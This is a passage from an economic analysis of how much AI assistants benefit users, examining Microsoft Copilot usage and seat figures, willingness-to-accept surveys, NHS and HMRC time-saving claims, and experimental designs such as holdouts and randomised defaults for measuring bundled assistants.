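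The November pilot had no group without AI, so it can't measure the total benefit, but there is little reason to think the slowdown of early 2025 still applies. A developer might have used AI every working day in both years, losing time in the first and saving it in the second, and the count of active users would not have changed.

### Asking for help that saves little time

AI can save a lot of time on programming tasks, which can take hours, but people also use it for things they could do in under a minute. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, correcting a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message.

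In the first experiment, a chatbot appeared below the box where participants typed their answers, and they used it for 47% of tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the chatbot's position may also have encouraged people to use it.

The second experiment randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Others had predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without.

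This weakens an assumption in the earlier model of chat windows, where people send a prompt if they expect the answer to be worth more than the effort. People may well decide that way, but here they expected to save about seven times as much time as they did, so a prompt is evidence of a benefit they expect but may not get.

The AI did make the work feel easier, however. Those who had to use it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone, although people had predicted a larger reduction. In the first experiment, AI users reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone, but they had chosen to use AI and may have found the tasks harder, so the random comparison is more reliable. The researchers also excluded wrong or poor answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7% of answers without AI and 2.3% with it, so AI may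 have improved accuracy a little, which the time savings don't include.

The third experiment tested whether using AI leads to more use. The researchers had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two on their own, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. A group that did no tasks beforehand chose AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so the increase seems to come from using AI. People who had used AI were also less likely to recognise that the easy tasks were faster without it.

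A company that gets people to try an assistant could therefore see more voluntary prompts afterwards, even for tasks where the assistant saves no time. The experiment measured people's choices only minutes later, so it is unclear how long this effect lasts. Participants may also have taken the instruction to use AI as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a better one might not have saved much more time on these tasks, because people spent nearly all their time writing the prompt (49 seconds on average) and dealing with the answer (another 38). A feature that needs no separate prompt, such as an AI Overview, could save more time.

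## Reported usage of bundled assistants

Technology companies can run holdout experiments on their own products, but they mostly publish totals. Microsoft has published several for its Copilot assistants, ranging from 15 million to 900 million people.

### Microsoft's totals

On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft (2025) reported monthly usage for all the AI features in its products and, separately, for its Copilots, which cover office work, programming, security, science, health and home use. In January 2026 it began reporting paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

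| Date | Figure | What it counts | How someone who never chose it could be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 900 million | Monthly users of AI features in any Microsoft product | The feature was in a program they already used |
| October 2025 | 150 million | Monthly users of any Copilot | Copilot came with their computer or work software |
| January 2026 | 15 million | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | Their employer bought the licence |
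| April 2026 | Over 20 million | The same | The same |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | The same | The same |

If the 900 million people Microsoft counted as using its AI features include all the Copilot users, five out of six of them did not use Copilot that month. Microsoft did not list the features or explain what counted as using one. The figure is evidence that Microsoft can put AI in front of a very large number of people, but it is almost no evidence that they would miss it if it were removed.

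The October total of 150 million is only slightly clearer. Windows Latest (2026), a news site about Microsoft's software, quotes Microsoft as saying that its consumer "Copilot experiences" include chat, a news feed, search, browsing and parts of the operating system. If the October total used the same list, it may include people who read the news feed but never asked Copilot anything.

Paid seats are firmer evidence, because someone chose to pay for them. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) compares the January figure of 15 million with Microsoft's 450 million commercial subscribers, which gives 3.3%. The figure excludes consumers, as well as employees who use only Copilot Chat, a more limited tool included with eligible business subscriptions at no extra charge. Microsoft said there were "multiples more" of these employees.

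By July, about 6.7% of Microsoft's commercial subscribers had a Copilot seat, or slightly less if we allow for growth in the number of subscribers. The number of seats had doubled in six months. These figures don't measure how many employees want Copilot, since most of them can't buy a seat for themselves at work.

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, grew from 26 million users in October 2025 to 50 million in July 2026. Microsoft did not say whether these totals count people who used it in the past month or everyone who has ever used it. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) puts GitHub Copilot's paid subscribers at 4.7 million, less than a tenth of the July total.

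### One prompt a month

Microsoft counts active users more strictly in its reports for administrators than its public totals suggest. According to its guide to the Copilot usage report, a licence holder becomes active by taking an intentional action, such as submitting a prompt. Opening the chat pane in Word does not count. This excludes people who click the Copilot icon by mistake, so an active user in these reports is much better evidence of interest than an impression.

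Some of the actions that count as active use take little effort, such as selecting "Summarize" above an email thread or looking at the AI notes after a recorded meeting. Since 11 December 2025, the count has also included people who view notes written by Facilitator, an AI note-taker for meetings, in Microsoft's Loop app. If one person switches on Facilitator, every licence holder who reads the notes in Loop counts as an active Copilot user. Good notes may be more useful to them than anything they would have got from a prompt, but they have not chosen to use Copilot in the way that someone typing a request has.

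In July 2025 Microsoft began counting prompts to the web version of Copilot Chat inside Outlook and Teams, which can raise reported usage even if people behave as before. A firm comparing its active users before and after that date would have to separate new use from use that Microsoft hadn't counted before. Meta's figures also depend on what counts as use. More than 4 million people use its AI product Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million prompt it, so counting only people who prompt it gives a figure about a quarter lower.

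In Microsoft's adoption report, an employer's administrator can define an active user as someone who used Copilot one day a week, one day every four weeks, or one day in the selected period.

On the July call, Microsoft (2026) said that customers now reached "high usage" within days of deployment, when it used to take months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. A firm with 1,000 licences has 80% monthly usage if 800 people each use Copilot once in a four-week month, an average of 0.8 uses per licence. If those uses are spread evenly over the month, only 200 people use Copilot in any one week, so weekly usage is 20%.

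Reaching that level within days is also easier than keeping it. A training session in which everyone tries one prompt could be enough to reach it. In the randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues, weekly use of Copilot was highest when people first got access, then fell by about a third.

ACORD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days* shows what can lie behind a nearly perfect monthly rate. ACORD, an insurance standards body, had 93 employees with Copilot, and 92 of them were active, a rate of 98.9%. It also published how many days they had used it in the past 28:

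| Days of use in 28 | Employees |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 23 |
| 6 to 10 | 31 |
| 11 to 15 | 22 |
| 16 to 20 | 14 |
| 21 to 28 | 2 |

At least 69 of the 93 people used Copilot on more than five days, which is hard to explain by accidental clicks. But a quarter used it on five days or fewer, and they count the same in the monthly rate as the two who used it nearly every day. ACORD calls near-daily use "the target behavior", so some employees may also have been trying to meet a target.

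### "On par with Outlook and Teams"

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that weekly engagement with Microsoft 365 Copilot had reached the same level as Outlook. In July, it said engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". Microsoft provided no number or definition in either announcement. *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), a Microsoft blog post from the following day, repeats the comparison, but its footnote cites only the earnings call.

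The claim could be true even if it describes only a minority of licence holders. At a firm with 1,000 Copilot licences, for example, 250 people might use Copilot in a typical week and 990 might use Outlook, with everyone in both groups active on five days. If engagement means the average number of days among that week's users, it is five for both products. If the average includes everyone with a licence, it is 1.25 days for Copilot and 4.95 for Outlook.

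Law (2026), in *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*, treats the comparison as closer to evidence of habit than a seat count is, but points out that outsiders can't check it. He also notes that Microsoft and outside analysts had described Copilot's usage in three ways within seven months, for different products.

Even a precise version would be an odd measure of benefit. If the people in the average use Copilot as routinely as Outlook, it has probably become part of their work. But people open Outlook because their colleagues' messages arrive there, whether or not they like it, and they would use it almost as much if it became somewhat worse.

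The July call also included a more informative figure. Conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, and that average does not rise simply because Microsoft sells more seats. The blog post reports triple-digit growth in users of two or more Copilot features, but its footnote shows that this is a count of people, so it would have grown with the number of seats even if each person's habits had stayed the same.

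More conversations may mean that people found more uses for Copilot, that they needed more attempts, or that the product now steers them into conversations. In April, Microsoft made Agent Mode, in which Copilot works through a document in several steps, the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The company also said that satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters, which points towards the first explanation. But it did not give the scale, so the scores could have risen from 10 to 20 out of 100 or from 40 to 80.

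### Where the 20–30% figure came from

Much less favorable reports circulated in the summer of 2026 that only 20% to 30% of paid Copilot seats were in use in a given week. The reports give different sources for the figure.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* attributes the figure to "enterprise surveys" in an unnamed report. Windows Latest refers to an unnamed industry report and separately mentions a memo from Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* says that the figure came from the memo. If so, it would be Microsoft's own data and much stronger evidence.

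The share of commercial subscribers who paid for Copilot, fewer than 4.5%, was public before news of the memo broke. Anyone could have worked it out from the 20 million seats that Microsoft announced in April, and The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* had already printed it. IDM, however, says that the memo revealed this share and that the memo's figures had not been public before. The Information, which first reported the memo, led with the plan to merge the consumer and business apps and cut unwanted features so that Copilot could "earn the right to exist".

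Most likely, IDM combined the memo with a survey estimate that was in the news at the same time, though the memo may have contained similar figures. None of the three outlets identifies the survey, the number of firms or the question asked. The estimate is not implausible, since weekly use settled at around 37% in the trial by Dillon and colleagues, but weekly use was 64% in the British civil service pilot. The estimate is too poorly documented to use as a measurement against Microsoft's claims.

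Digital Trends also multiplied the estimate by the April seat count to get 4 to 6 million weekly users, or about 1% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers. That percentage makes Copilot look less useful than the evidence warrants, because more than 95% of those customers had no paid seat in April and could not have used the full product.

### Employers' decisions

Microsoft added about 10 million Copilot seats between April and July 2026. On its July call it named 14 large buyers that together account for nearly 2 million seats. They include NHS England, which is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff, and the accounting firm EY, which has deployed a suite that includes Copilot to 400,000. Some of the 2 million seats may have been added before the quarter or may be planned for later. If all of them were new, purchasing decisions by management at 14 organizations would account for about a fifth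 of the quarter's growth.

Managers have reasons to choose carefully. Windows Latest gives the price for large firms as $30 per user per month, or $36 million a year for 100,000 employees at full price. Managers can also check the results of a pilot before paying for everyone. In October 2025, Microsoft said that a large majority of its enterprise customers had come back to buy more seats. This is better evidence than a first purchase, because by then managers had seen usage reports and heard complaints. A firm that keeps expanding a tool at this price probably believes it is getting some value from it.

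The time savings reported for Copilot may rest on weak measurements. According to Microsoft, NHS England expanded its use after a trial in which Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, and Lloyds Banking Group saves 46 minutes per employee. The NHS figure comes to 3.6 hours over a five-day week, nearly three times the 1.3 hours that software logs showed for email in the trial by Dillon and colleagues. Copilot has improved since that trial, and it can save time outside email. But Microsoft did not tell investors how either organisation had measured the savings, and people's own estimates can be far off, as METR found with programmers.

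According to the October 2025 call, staff at PwC, another accounting firm, had interacted with Copilot more than 30 million times in six months. PwC had over 200,000 seats at the end of that period, 155,000 of them added in the latest quarter. If all the seats had been there for the full six months, the average would be just over one interaction per person per working day. If the new seats had all arrived at the end, the 45,000 earlier users would have averaged about five. Either average is compatible with a useful product, though both are lower than a reader might expect from the 30 million total.

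Companies can also buy seats for an assistant faster than their employees learn to use it. Holmes reports in *Microsoft Offers Training Funds for Copilot AI Customers* that Microsoft's leaders had warned that many employees at paying firms were not using Copilot much. IT executives told him that many workers were not good at using the features. In response, Microsoft offered some large customers money for training. If the executives are right, low usage partly reflects a lack of skill, and Copilot could help more people than it does.

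Training can make an assistant more useful, but some other ways of raising usage only make it more visible. In the usage report for Copilot Chat, Microsoft recommends that administrators pin Copilot to make it easier for employees to find in Teams and Outlook. If the number of active users then rises, the report doesn't show whether employees had wanted Copilot but couldn't find it, or started using it because it was now in front of them.

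### Growth rates and default billing

Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot users on its October 2026 call. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Seats had only doubled between January and July, so if the two figures cover the same people, the average seat is probably getting much more use. That would be a change from the picture of unused licences. But Microsoft was merging its consumer and business versions at the time and did not say which the daily figure covered.

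The merger may also affect outside estimates of Copilot use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Microsoft 365 app would become the "Microsoft Copilot" app. Under Microsoft's rule, a person who opens it to find a spreadsheet is not an active Copilot user. A research firm that tracks how many people open each app could easily count that person as one.

Millward also reports that 90% of Copilot queries used "auto mode", which picks an AI model for each request. Microsoft said in April that automatic routing was part of the default setup in Copilot's chat. If people get auto mode without changing anything, 90% is roughly what we would expect from a default that works tolerably well. The other 10% of queries may be more informative, because at least some of the people who made them compared the models.

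Spending on Copilot is becoming harder to interpret for the same reason. Besides selling seats, Microsoft now charges for some features by usage. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors that this ties spending directly to the value AI agents deliver. For businesses with up to 300 seats, usage-based billing has been on by default since 1 December 2026, with a preset limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Customers can turn it off by having the limit set to zero.

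A business that reads its bill each month and keeps paying has good reason to think the features are worth it, but another may not realise that its employees' requests now cost extra. Revenue will include payments from both, so it will be better evidence of benefit after customers have had several bills and a chance to change the limit.

### Assistants that people look for

Microsoft's placement of Copilot has often failed to produce much usage, which is the best evidence against dismissing usage figures. Copilot comes installed on Windows 11, which had a billion users in January 2026. Law cites estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, of how many people used each assistant's app daily in February. The figure for Claude, from Moneywise and the same firm, is for early March.

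| Assistant | Estimated daily users | How people usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 440 million | Visiting the website or installing the app |
| Gemini | 82 million | Installing the app, or finding it on their phone |
| Claude | 9 million | Visiting the website or installing the app |
| Copilot | 6 million | Finding it on their computer, or installing the app |

The Copilot estimate leaves out people who use it inside Office. Even so, if prominent placement were enough to make people use a chat assistant every day, the Copilot app should have had far more than 6 million daily users. It had fewer than Claude, which had no comparable placement on computers. Microsoft has since reduced Copilot's branding in some Windows apps and let Office users hide its floating button.

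ChatGPT has passed a billion monthly users, largely because people sought it out. Its total is therefore much closer to an opt-in figure than Microsoft's count of 900 million users of its AI features, and opt-in figures are the more informative kind in the earlier model. Many ChatGPT users may never have tried a rival, but a billion people would be unlikely to seek out an assistant that helped almost none of them.

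Figures on paying users support the same conclusion. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst quoted by Foley, compares Copilot's 15 million seats with the roughly 35 million paying users OpenAI claimed in summer 2025. Because OpenAI had only its product to attract them, he concludes that Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI. Most of OpenAI's subscribers were also consumers spending their own money rather than an employer's. But the comparison is partly out of date, because the number of Copilot seats has doubled since January.

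Google's AI Overviews appear whether or not people want them, but people have to open the Gemini app, so the app's user count is the better guide to whether they want an assistant from Google. Meta's assistant is harder to classify because some of the prompts it gets through WhatsApp's search bar may be failed searches for a contact.

Placement may still matter once people want an assistant. In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* described internal figures on how many people use Anthropic's features for working with Claude inside Office apps. These are Microsoft's own numbers about a competitor, published shortly after Anthropic's plans had worried Microsoft's investors. If they are right, Claude has more daily users than Copilot as a separate app but has made less headway inside Microsoft's programs. Copilot may be better at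 Office work, or people may use it because it is already there. Microsoft could find out by letting a random group of employees try both and then asking them to choose, as Allcott and colleagues did with Google and Bing.

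## Surveys and valuations: asking what an assistant is worth

Usage totals don't measure how much people would lose if an assistant disappeared. Economists have tried to measure that loss by offering people money to go without a service and seeing who accepts. The smallest payment someone would take is called their willingness to accept. If a person would give up AI for a month for $10 but not for $9, a month of AI is worth about $10 more to them than whatever they would use instead.

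### Real offers for giving up Facebook

*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) introduced the method that researchers have since applied to AI. The three economists recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users and gave each person a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum, which varied from $1 to $1,000.

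A single answer reveals little, since someone who refuses $50 might accept $51 or might want $5,000. But by offering many people different prices, researchers can estimate what share of users would keep the service at each price. The price that half of them would accept is the median valuation. Plotting the shares against price gives a curve, and the area under it is the average valuation. Multiplying that average by the number of users gives the total consumer surplus, which is what people gain from a product beyond what they pay for it.

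The Facebook offers were real. The researchers told participants they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, and they paid at the end of the month after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. Someone willing to leave for $50 therefore risked missing out on the money by refusing. Refusing a hypothetical offer costs nothing, so people can answer carelessly or to make a point. *How much is social media worth?* used auctions with real money for the same reason. People bid the compensation they would need to leave Facebook, and they had nothing to gain by exaggerating because someone else's bid set the payment.

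The median valuation of a month of Facebook was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the fall could be due to chance. In a laboratory experiment with European students, the medians for a month ranged from €536 for WhatsApp to €0 for Twitter, with Facebook at €97. So services that each have hundreds of millions of users can differ greatly in how much a typical person values them.

### What Americans would want for giving up AI

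In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in the Wall Street Journal. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their conclusion that Americans gained about $97 billion from these tools in 2024, while the main companies earned about $7 billion from them in the United States. To get the $97 billion figure, Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) also quotes this calculation.

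Slides by Collis show how widely the valuations varied. Offered $1 to give up AI for a month, 56% of users would keep it. At $20, 42% would keep it, and at $400, 12% would.

The $98 probably comes from a survey in July 2025, which produced the same average. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median valuation was only 52 cents, so $97 billion may be too high for 2024 itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since published fuller results:

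| Survey | Users surveyed | Average valuation per month | Median valuation per month | Estimated US users | Total surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

An update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. In the March survey, the researchers asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning.

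This is the best evidence that heavy use of AI goes with a large benefit. The respondents had used the tools and could judge what losing them would mean. The researchers made several cautious choices, such as counting nobody's valuation above $500 and including only adults under 65 in the total. Hypothetical questions may inflate the answers, but a similar inflation each time wouldn't explain the 27% rise in the average. Even if the answers overstated true valuations fivefold, Americans would still gain about $34 billion a year, more than twice the paper's figure of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools.

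The total depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of all users would apparently give up every AI tool for a month for about $11, but in March, 12% of respondents refused even $500. Since each of them counts as $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half the total surplus. Some may rely on AI for work worth thousands of dollars a month, in which case the estimate is too low. Others may have refused because they lost nothing by refusing.

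The surveys also measure the value of AI tools as a group, which a company can't claim for its own assistant. Suppose someone has ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and uses whichever is nearest. They might want $100 to give up all three but no payment to give up just one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, and suggest the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

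### When having something makes it worth more

People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that the first amount, called willingness to accept, is the right measure for something people already have. The 2019 paper adds that the gap can be very large for free digital services, partly because people object to paying for something they are used to getting free.

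When an assistant is the default, its estimated value can depend heavily on whether it is measured by what people would pay to get it or by what they would accept to give it up. Suppose ten million people would each pay $5 a month for an assistant if their phones lacked one, but would want $20 a month to give it up once they had it. If the phone's maker switches it on for everyone, a survey of what they would accept will put the benefit at $200 million a month. If the maker leaves it off, the same people would pay only $50 million a month. A default can therefore raise an assistant's valuation as well as its usage, much as the bulb already in the socket seemed more attractive in the light-bulb experiment, so high usage and high valuations may not be independent evidence.

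High valuations don't guarantee that people are better off, either. Hunt Allcott, who also led the search-engine experiment, tested this with Luca Braghieri and colleagues in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

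Those who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time with family and friends and knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the other group and put a lower value on it. Many seem to have learned only by leaving that they had overestimated how much they would miss it.

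The experiment left out the people who valued Facebook most, and a well-being survey could miss some of what Facebook gives people, such as the news. We also have good reason to expect AI assistants to do better, since a finished spreadsheet is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's mood. Still, habit could inflate valuations of AI too, and so could the feeling of being more capable, which people may get from an assistant even when they doubt its accuracy. Researchers could test this by paying a random group of AI users to stop for a month and comparing how much they get done, how they feel and what they would then pay.

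### Wanting what everyone else has

Some people value a product only because others use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), college students made choices about leaving TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. The standard measure, in which one person leaves while everyone else stays, implied that students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm the platforms do to people who don't use them, the estimated benefit became a loss.

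On average, TikTok users in a 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted $59 to leave the platform for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 for other students to leave along with them. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. These answers are consistent because the students preferred having TikTok to being the only one without it, but would have liked it best if nobody had it.

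People who give up an AI assistant don't lose touch with friends or miss a feed, so this problem is probably smaller for assistants. It could still arise where people compete. A student may want $100 to give up AI for a month because classmates will still use it to polish their essays, yet prefer that nobody had it. In the AI surveys, each person considers giving up AI while everyone else keeps using it, so the student's answer would count as a $100 benefit. Other people's use makes little difference to a programmer who just wants working code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out effects on others, good or bad, and nobody knows how large these are.

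### Reported time savings and Danish pay records

Many surveys ask how much time an assistant saves, which sounds more concrete than asking what it is worth. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared such answers with government records of each respondent's pay and hours. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including teaching, software development and office work.

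At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided one and trained people to use it, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users where employers encouraged use and about 4% more where they did not, but records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Afterwards, the pay and hours of users and non-users moved together so closely that the researchers could rule out an average effect above 2%. They detected no effect on pay even among people who reported saving over an hour a day.

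The reported savings may still have been real. The 2025 version by Humlum and Vestergaard put the average saving at only 3% of working time. If employers had passed all of that on in higher pay, the study should have detected the increase, but it could easily have missed an increase a third as large. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so the gain may have gone to their employers. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no company accounts after 2022. Workers may also have overestimated their savings, as METR's developers did when AI was slowing them down.

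The one change in the records was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation by December 2024. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped these users learn unfamiliar work, although people also tend to change occupations when the new one pays better.

### Where the NHS's 43 minutes came from

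The best-known time saving for a workplace assistant is the 43 minutes a day that Microsoft cites for NHS staff using Copilot. It comes from the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, an October 2025 press release about a trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations. The press release doesn't explain how the saving was measured, but it quotes the head of Microsoft UK calling the figure "a reported 43 minutes", which suggests that staff estimated it themselves.

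Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* explains the figure more fully, based on report details that Private Eye magazine obtained through a freedom of information request. According to this account, the figure comes from staff members' own estimates in 86 case studies (69 elsewhere in the report), which the participating organisations had nominated as successes. Accenture, which sells Copilot installations, wrote the report. The report also gives savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day. Office Watch is a persistent critic of Microsoft's claims and is relaying another publication's story, but the details fit the wording of the press release.

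Other numbers in the press release look like assumptions multiplied by totals. It says Copilot could save 83,333 hours of note-taking a month, and that NHS staff hold over a million online meetings a month. Saving exactly five minutes in each of a million meetings comes to 83,333 hours. The press release also says a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month. At 43 minutes a day, about 27,000 people would save that much, fewer than took part in the trial. When NHS England announced Copilot for 505,000 staff in June 2026, it cited the 43 minutes again.

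Other British trials of Copilot found smaller savings. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports 26 minutes a day among 20,000 civil servants, 82% of whom would not want to work without it again. In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, Arzilli, Lynch and Page estimate 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC estimated that participants saved about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, after adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

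HMRC's figure is the most credible of these because it used random allocation and adjustments, though it still relies on people's own estimates. It is also close to the 1.3 hours a week that Dillon and colleagues found in email logs. Even a saving this small, well below the NHS's 43 minutes, could justify the cost of Copilot. Office Watch puts the NHS deal at around £120 million, or about £238 per person. Twelve minutes a day is about 45 hours over 225 working days, so the deal would pay for itself within a year if an hour of staff time were worth more than about £5.30 and people put the time to good use.

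### People who looked for AI and people who got it at work

None of the valuation surveys separates people who sought out an assistant from people who were given one. The questionnaire by Brynjolfsson and colleagues asks which tools people use, including AI "embedded in existing software", but not how they came to use them. Even its question about paid subscriptions includes those paid for by an employer, which may help explain why subscribers valued AI only slightly more than other users did.

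In the Danish study, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, the figures were 93% and 28%. If the workplaces were otherwise alike, more than half of the chatbot users in the second group would not have tried one at work without their employer's efforts.

Humlum and Vestergaard point out that if people take up chatbots according to how much they gain, the extra users brought in by employers' encouragement should gain less and lower the average. Instead, users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported larger time savings and better work. This is a good sign for assistants people didn't seek out, but encouragement may also have helped existing users, or led people to report what their managers hoped to hear. The researchers don't try to separate these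 effects. When employers supplied a chatbot or training without encouraging its use, which is more like bundling an assistant with other software, the reported gains were smaller.

HMRC allocated licences at random, so its results show what people reported after receiving a licence they had not chosen, but not whether volunteers would have gained more. The Department for Business and Trade's pilot compared volunteers with randomly chosen staff, but too few of the randomly chosen staff kept diaries for a reliable comparison.

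Without this information, we can't apply the average valuation to people who get an assistant by default. Suppose 60% of the users in the March survey had sought out AI and valued it at $200 a month, while the other 40% had come across it in a phone or office program and valued it at $11.25. The average would be $124.50, the same as if every user valued it at $124.50. Suppose companies then switch on an assistant for 50 million more people like those in the second group. Using the average would add about $75 billion a year to the estimated benefit, but the real gain would be less than $7 billion.

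The newest survey gives slight evidence that later users get less out of AI. Between March and July 2026, the number of users grew while the average valuation fell a little. But the fall was small enough that it could be chance, and both had risen over the previous eight months.

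## Evaluating an assistant whose users did not choose it

To learn what an assistant does for people who never looked for it, a company has to run an experiment that varies who has the assistant, whether it is on by default, or whether people must choose to have it on or off. Large software companies already run such experiments, though often to find out what raises engagement.

### Five designs

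| Design | What it shows | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | The average effect of having the assistant available | Some people go without it, perhaps for months | Which people benefit, and effects on their colleagues |
| Randomised default | The effect on people who use the assistant only because it starts switched on | It needs many participants, since the default changes only some people's use | The effect on people who would have turned it on themselves |
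| Active choice after a trial | How many people want the assistant once they know it | Everyone has to stop and answer a question | Errors people never notice, and how much they gain |
| Removal test | How many users take the trouble to get the assistant back | It disrupts people who rely on it | People who want it back but can't find the setting |
| Outcome checks on finished tasks | Whether the work is faster or better | Somebody has to grade the work | Benefits outside the chosen tasks |

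Outcome checks need a comparison group, so they work best inside a holdout or a randomised default.

The AI Overviews experiment was a holdout, which was fairly simple to run because one person's search results don't affect another's. Holdouts are harder in offices, where one person's work affects others. If an employee with an assistant sends clearer notes to the whole team, colleagues without it benefit too, and the comparison understates the assistant's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how people affect each other, which here would mean assigning whole teams to work with or without the assistant.

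Another risk described in the guidelines is that people in the comparison group may use AI without permission, which would spoil a study comparing AI with no AI. But the benefit of a bundled assistant depends on what people would otherwise use. Dillon and colleagues note that employees without Copilot could still have used tools such as ChatGPT, so a small difference between the groups might mean that Copilot adds little to what people can already get.

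An active choice after a trial, like the delayed choice screen simulated for search engines, lets people judge from experience. A removal test takes more effort from users, because the company switches the assistant off for a random group and counts who switches it back on. If it does this silently, some people won't notice and others won't know where to look, so it should tell a random half of the group where the setting is. Suppose 15% of the uninformed half turn the assistant back on, compared with 40% of the informed half. Then at least 25% of users wanted it enough to click but wouldn't have turned it back on without being told where the setting was. Some of the 40% may be acting out of habit. The company could check this by waiting a few weeks before telling another group about the setting.

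### Randomising the default

Suppose a company switches its assistant on for a random half of new customers and leaves it off for the rest, and anyone can change the setting. As in the earlier model, 70% of the first group use it and 18% of the second. The first group saves 2 more minutes a week on average, counting people who never touch the assistant. The default changed what 52% of people did, so if the whole difference comes from them, each saves:

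2 / (0.70 − 0.18) = 2 / 0.52 ≈ 3.8 minutes a week

Economists call the default an instrument in this calculation, meaning something that affects the result only by changing whether people use the assistant. The 2 minutes is the effect of the company's policy on the average customer, and the 3.8 minutes is the effect of using the assistant on someone who uses it because it is the default. Which figure matters depends on the decision. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial that allowed some students to use AI, notes that institutions can permit AI but can't force students to use it. A college setting its rules may therefore care more about the effect of permitting AI than the effect of using it.

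The calculation works only if the company assigns the default at random and the default changes use by a reasonable amount. If only 2% of people used the assistant because of the default, any error in the 2-minute figure would be multiplied by 50. There must also be no one who uses the assistant only when it starts switched off. Finally, the default must affect people's time only by changing whether they use the assistant, which is the easiest condition to break by accident.

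A notification could violate this assumption. Suppose the company tells the first group that the assistant is on and suggests trying it for email. The 18% who would have used it anyway may now use it more and save an extra 3 minutes each. That would add 0.54 minutes to the group's average, leaving 1.46 minutes from the people who use the assistant only because it is on by default, or 2.8 minutes for each of them. The original estimate would be more than a third too high.

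A slower page would have the opposite effect. Suppose the software loads more slowly for everyone in the first group, including those who turn the assistant off, and each of them loses half a minute a week. For the net gain to be 2 minutes per person, the assistant must have saved 2.5 minutes per person in the group, or 4.8 minutes for each person moved. The 2-minute figure would still be right for the policy as a whole, because the slower page is part of what customers get.

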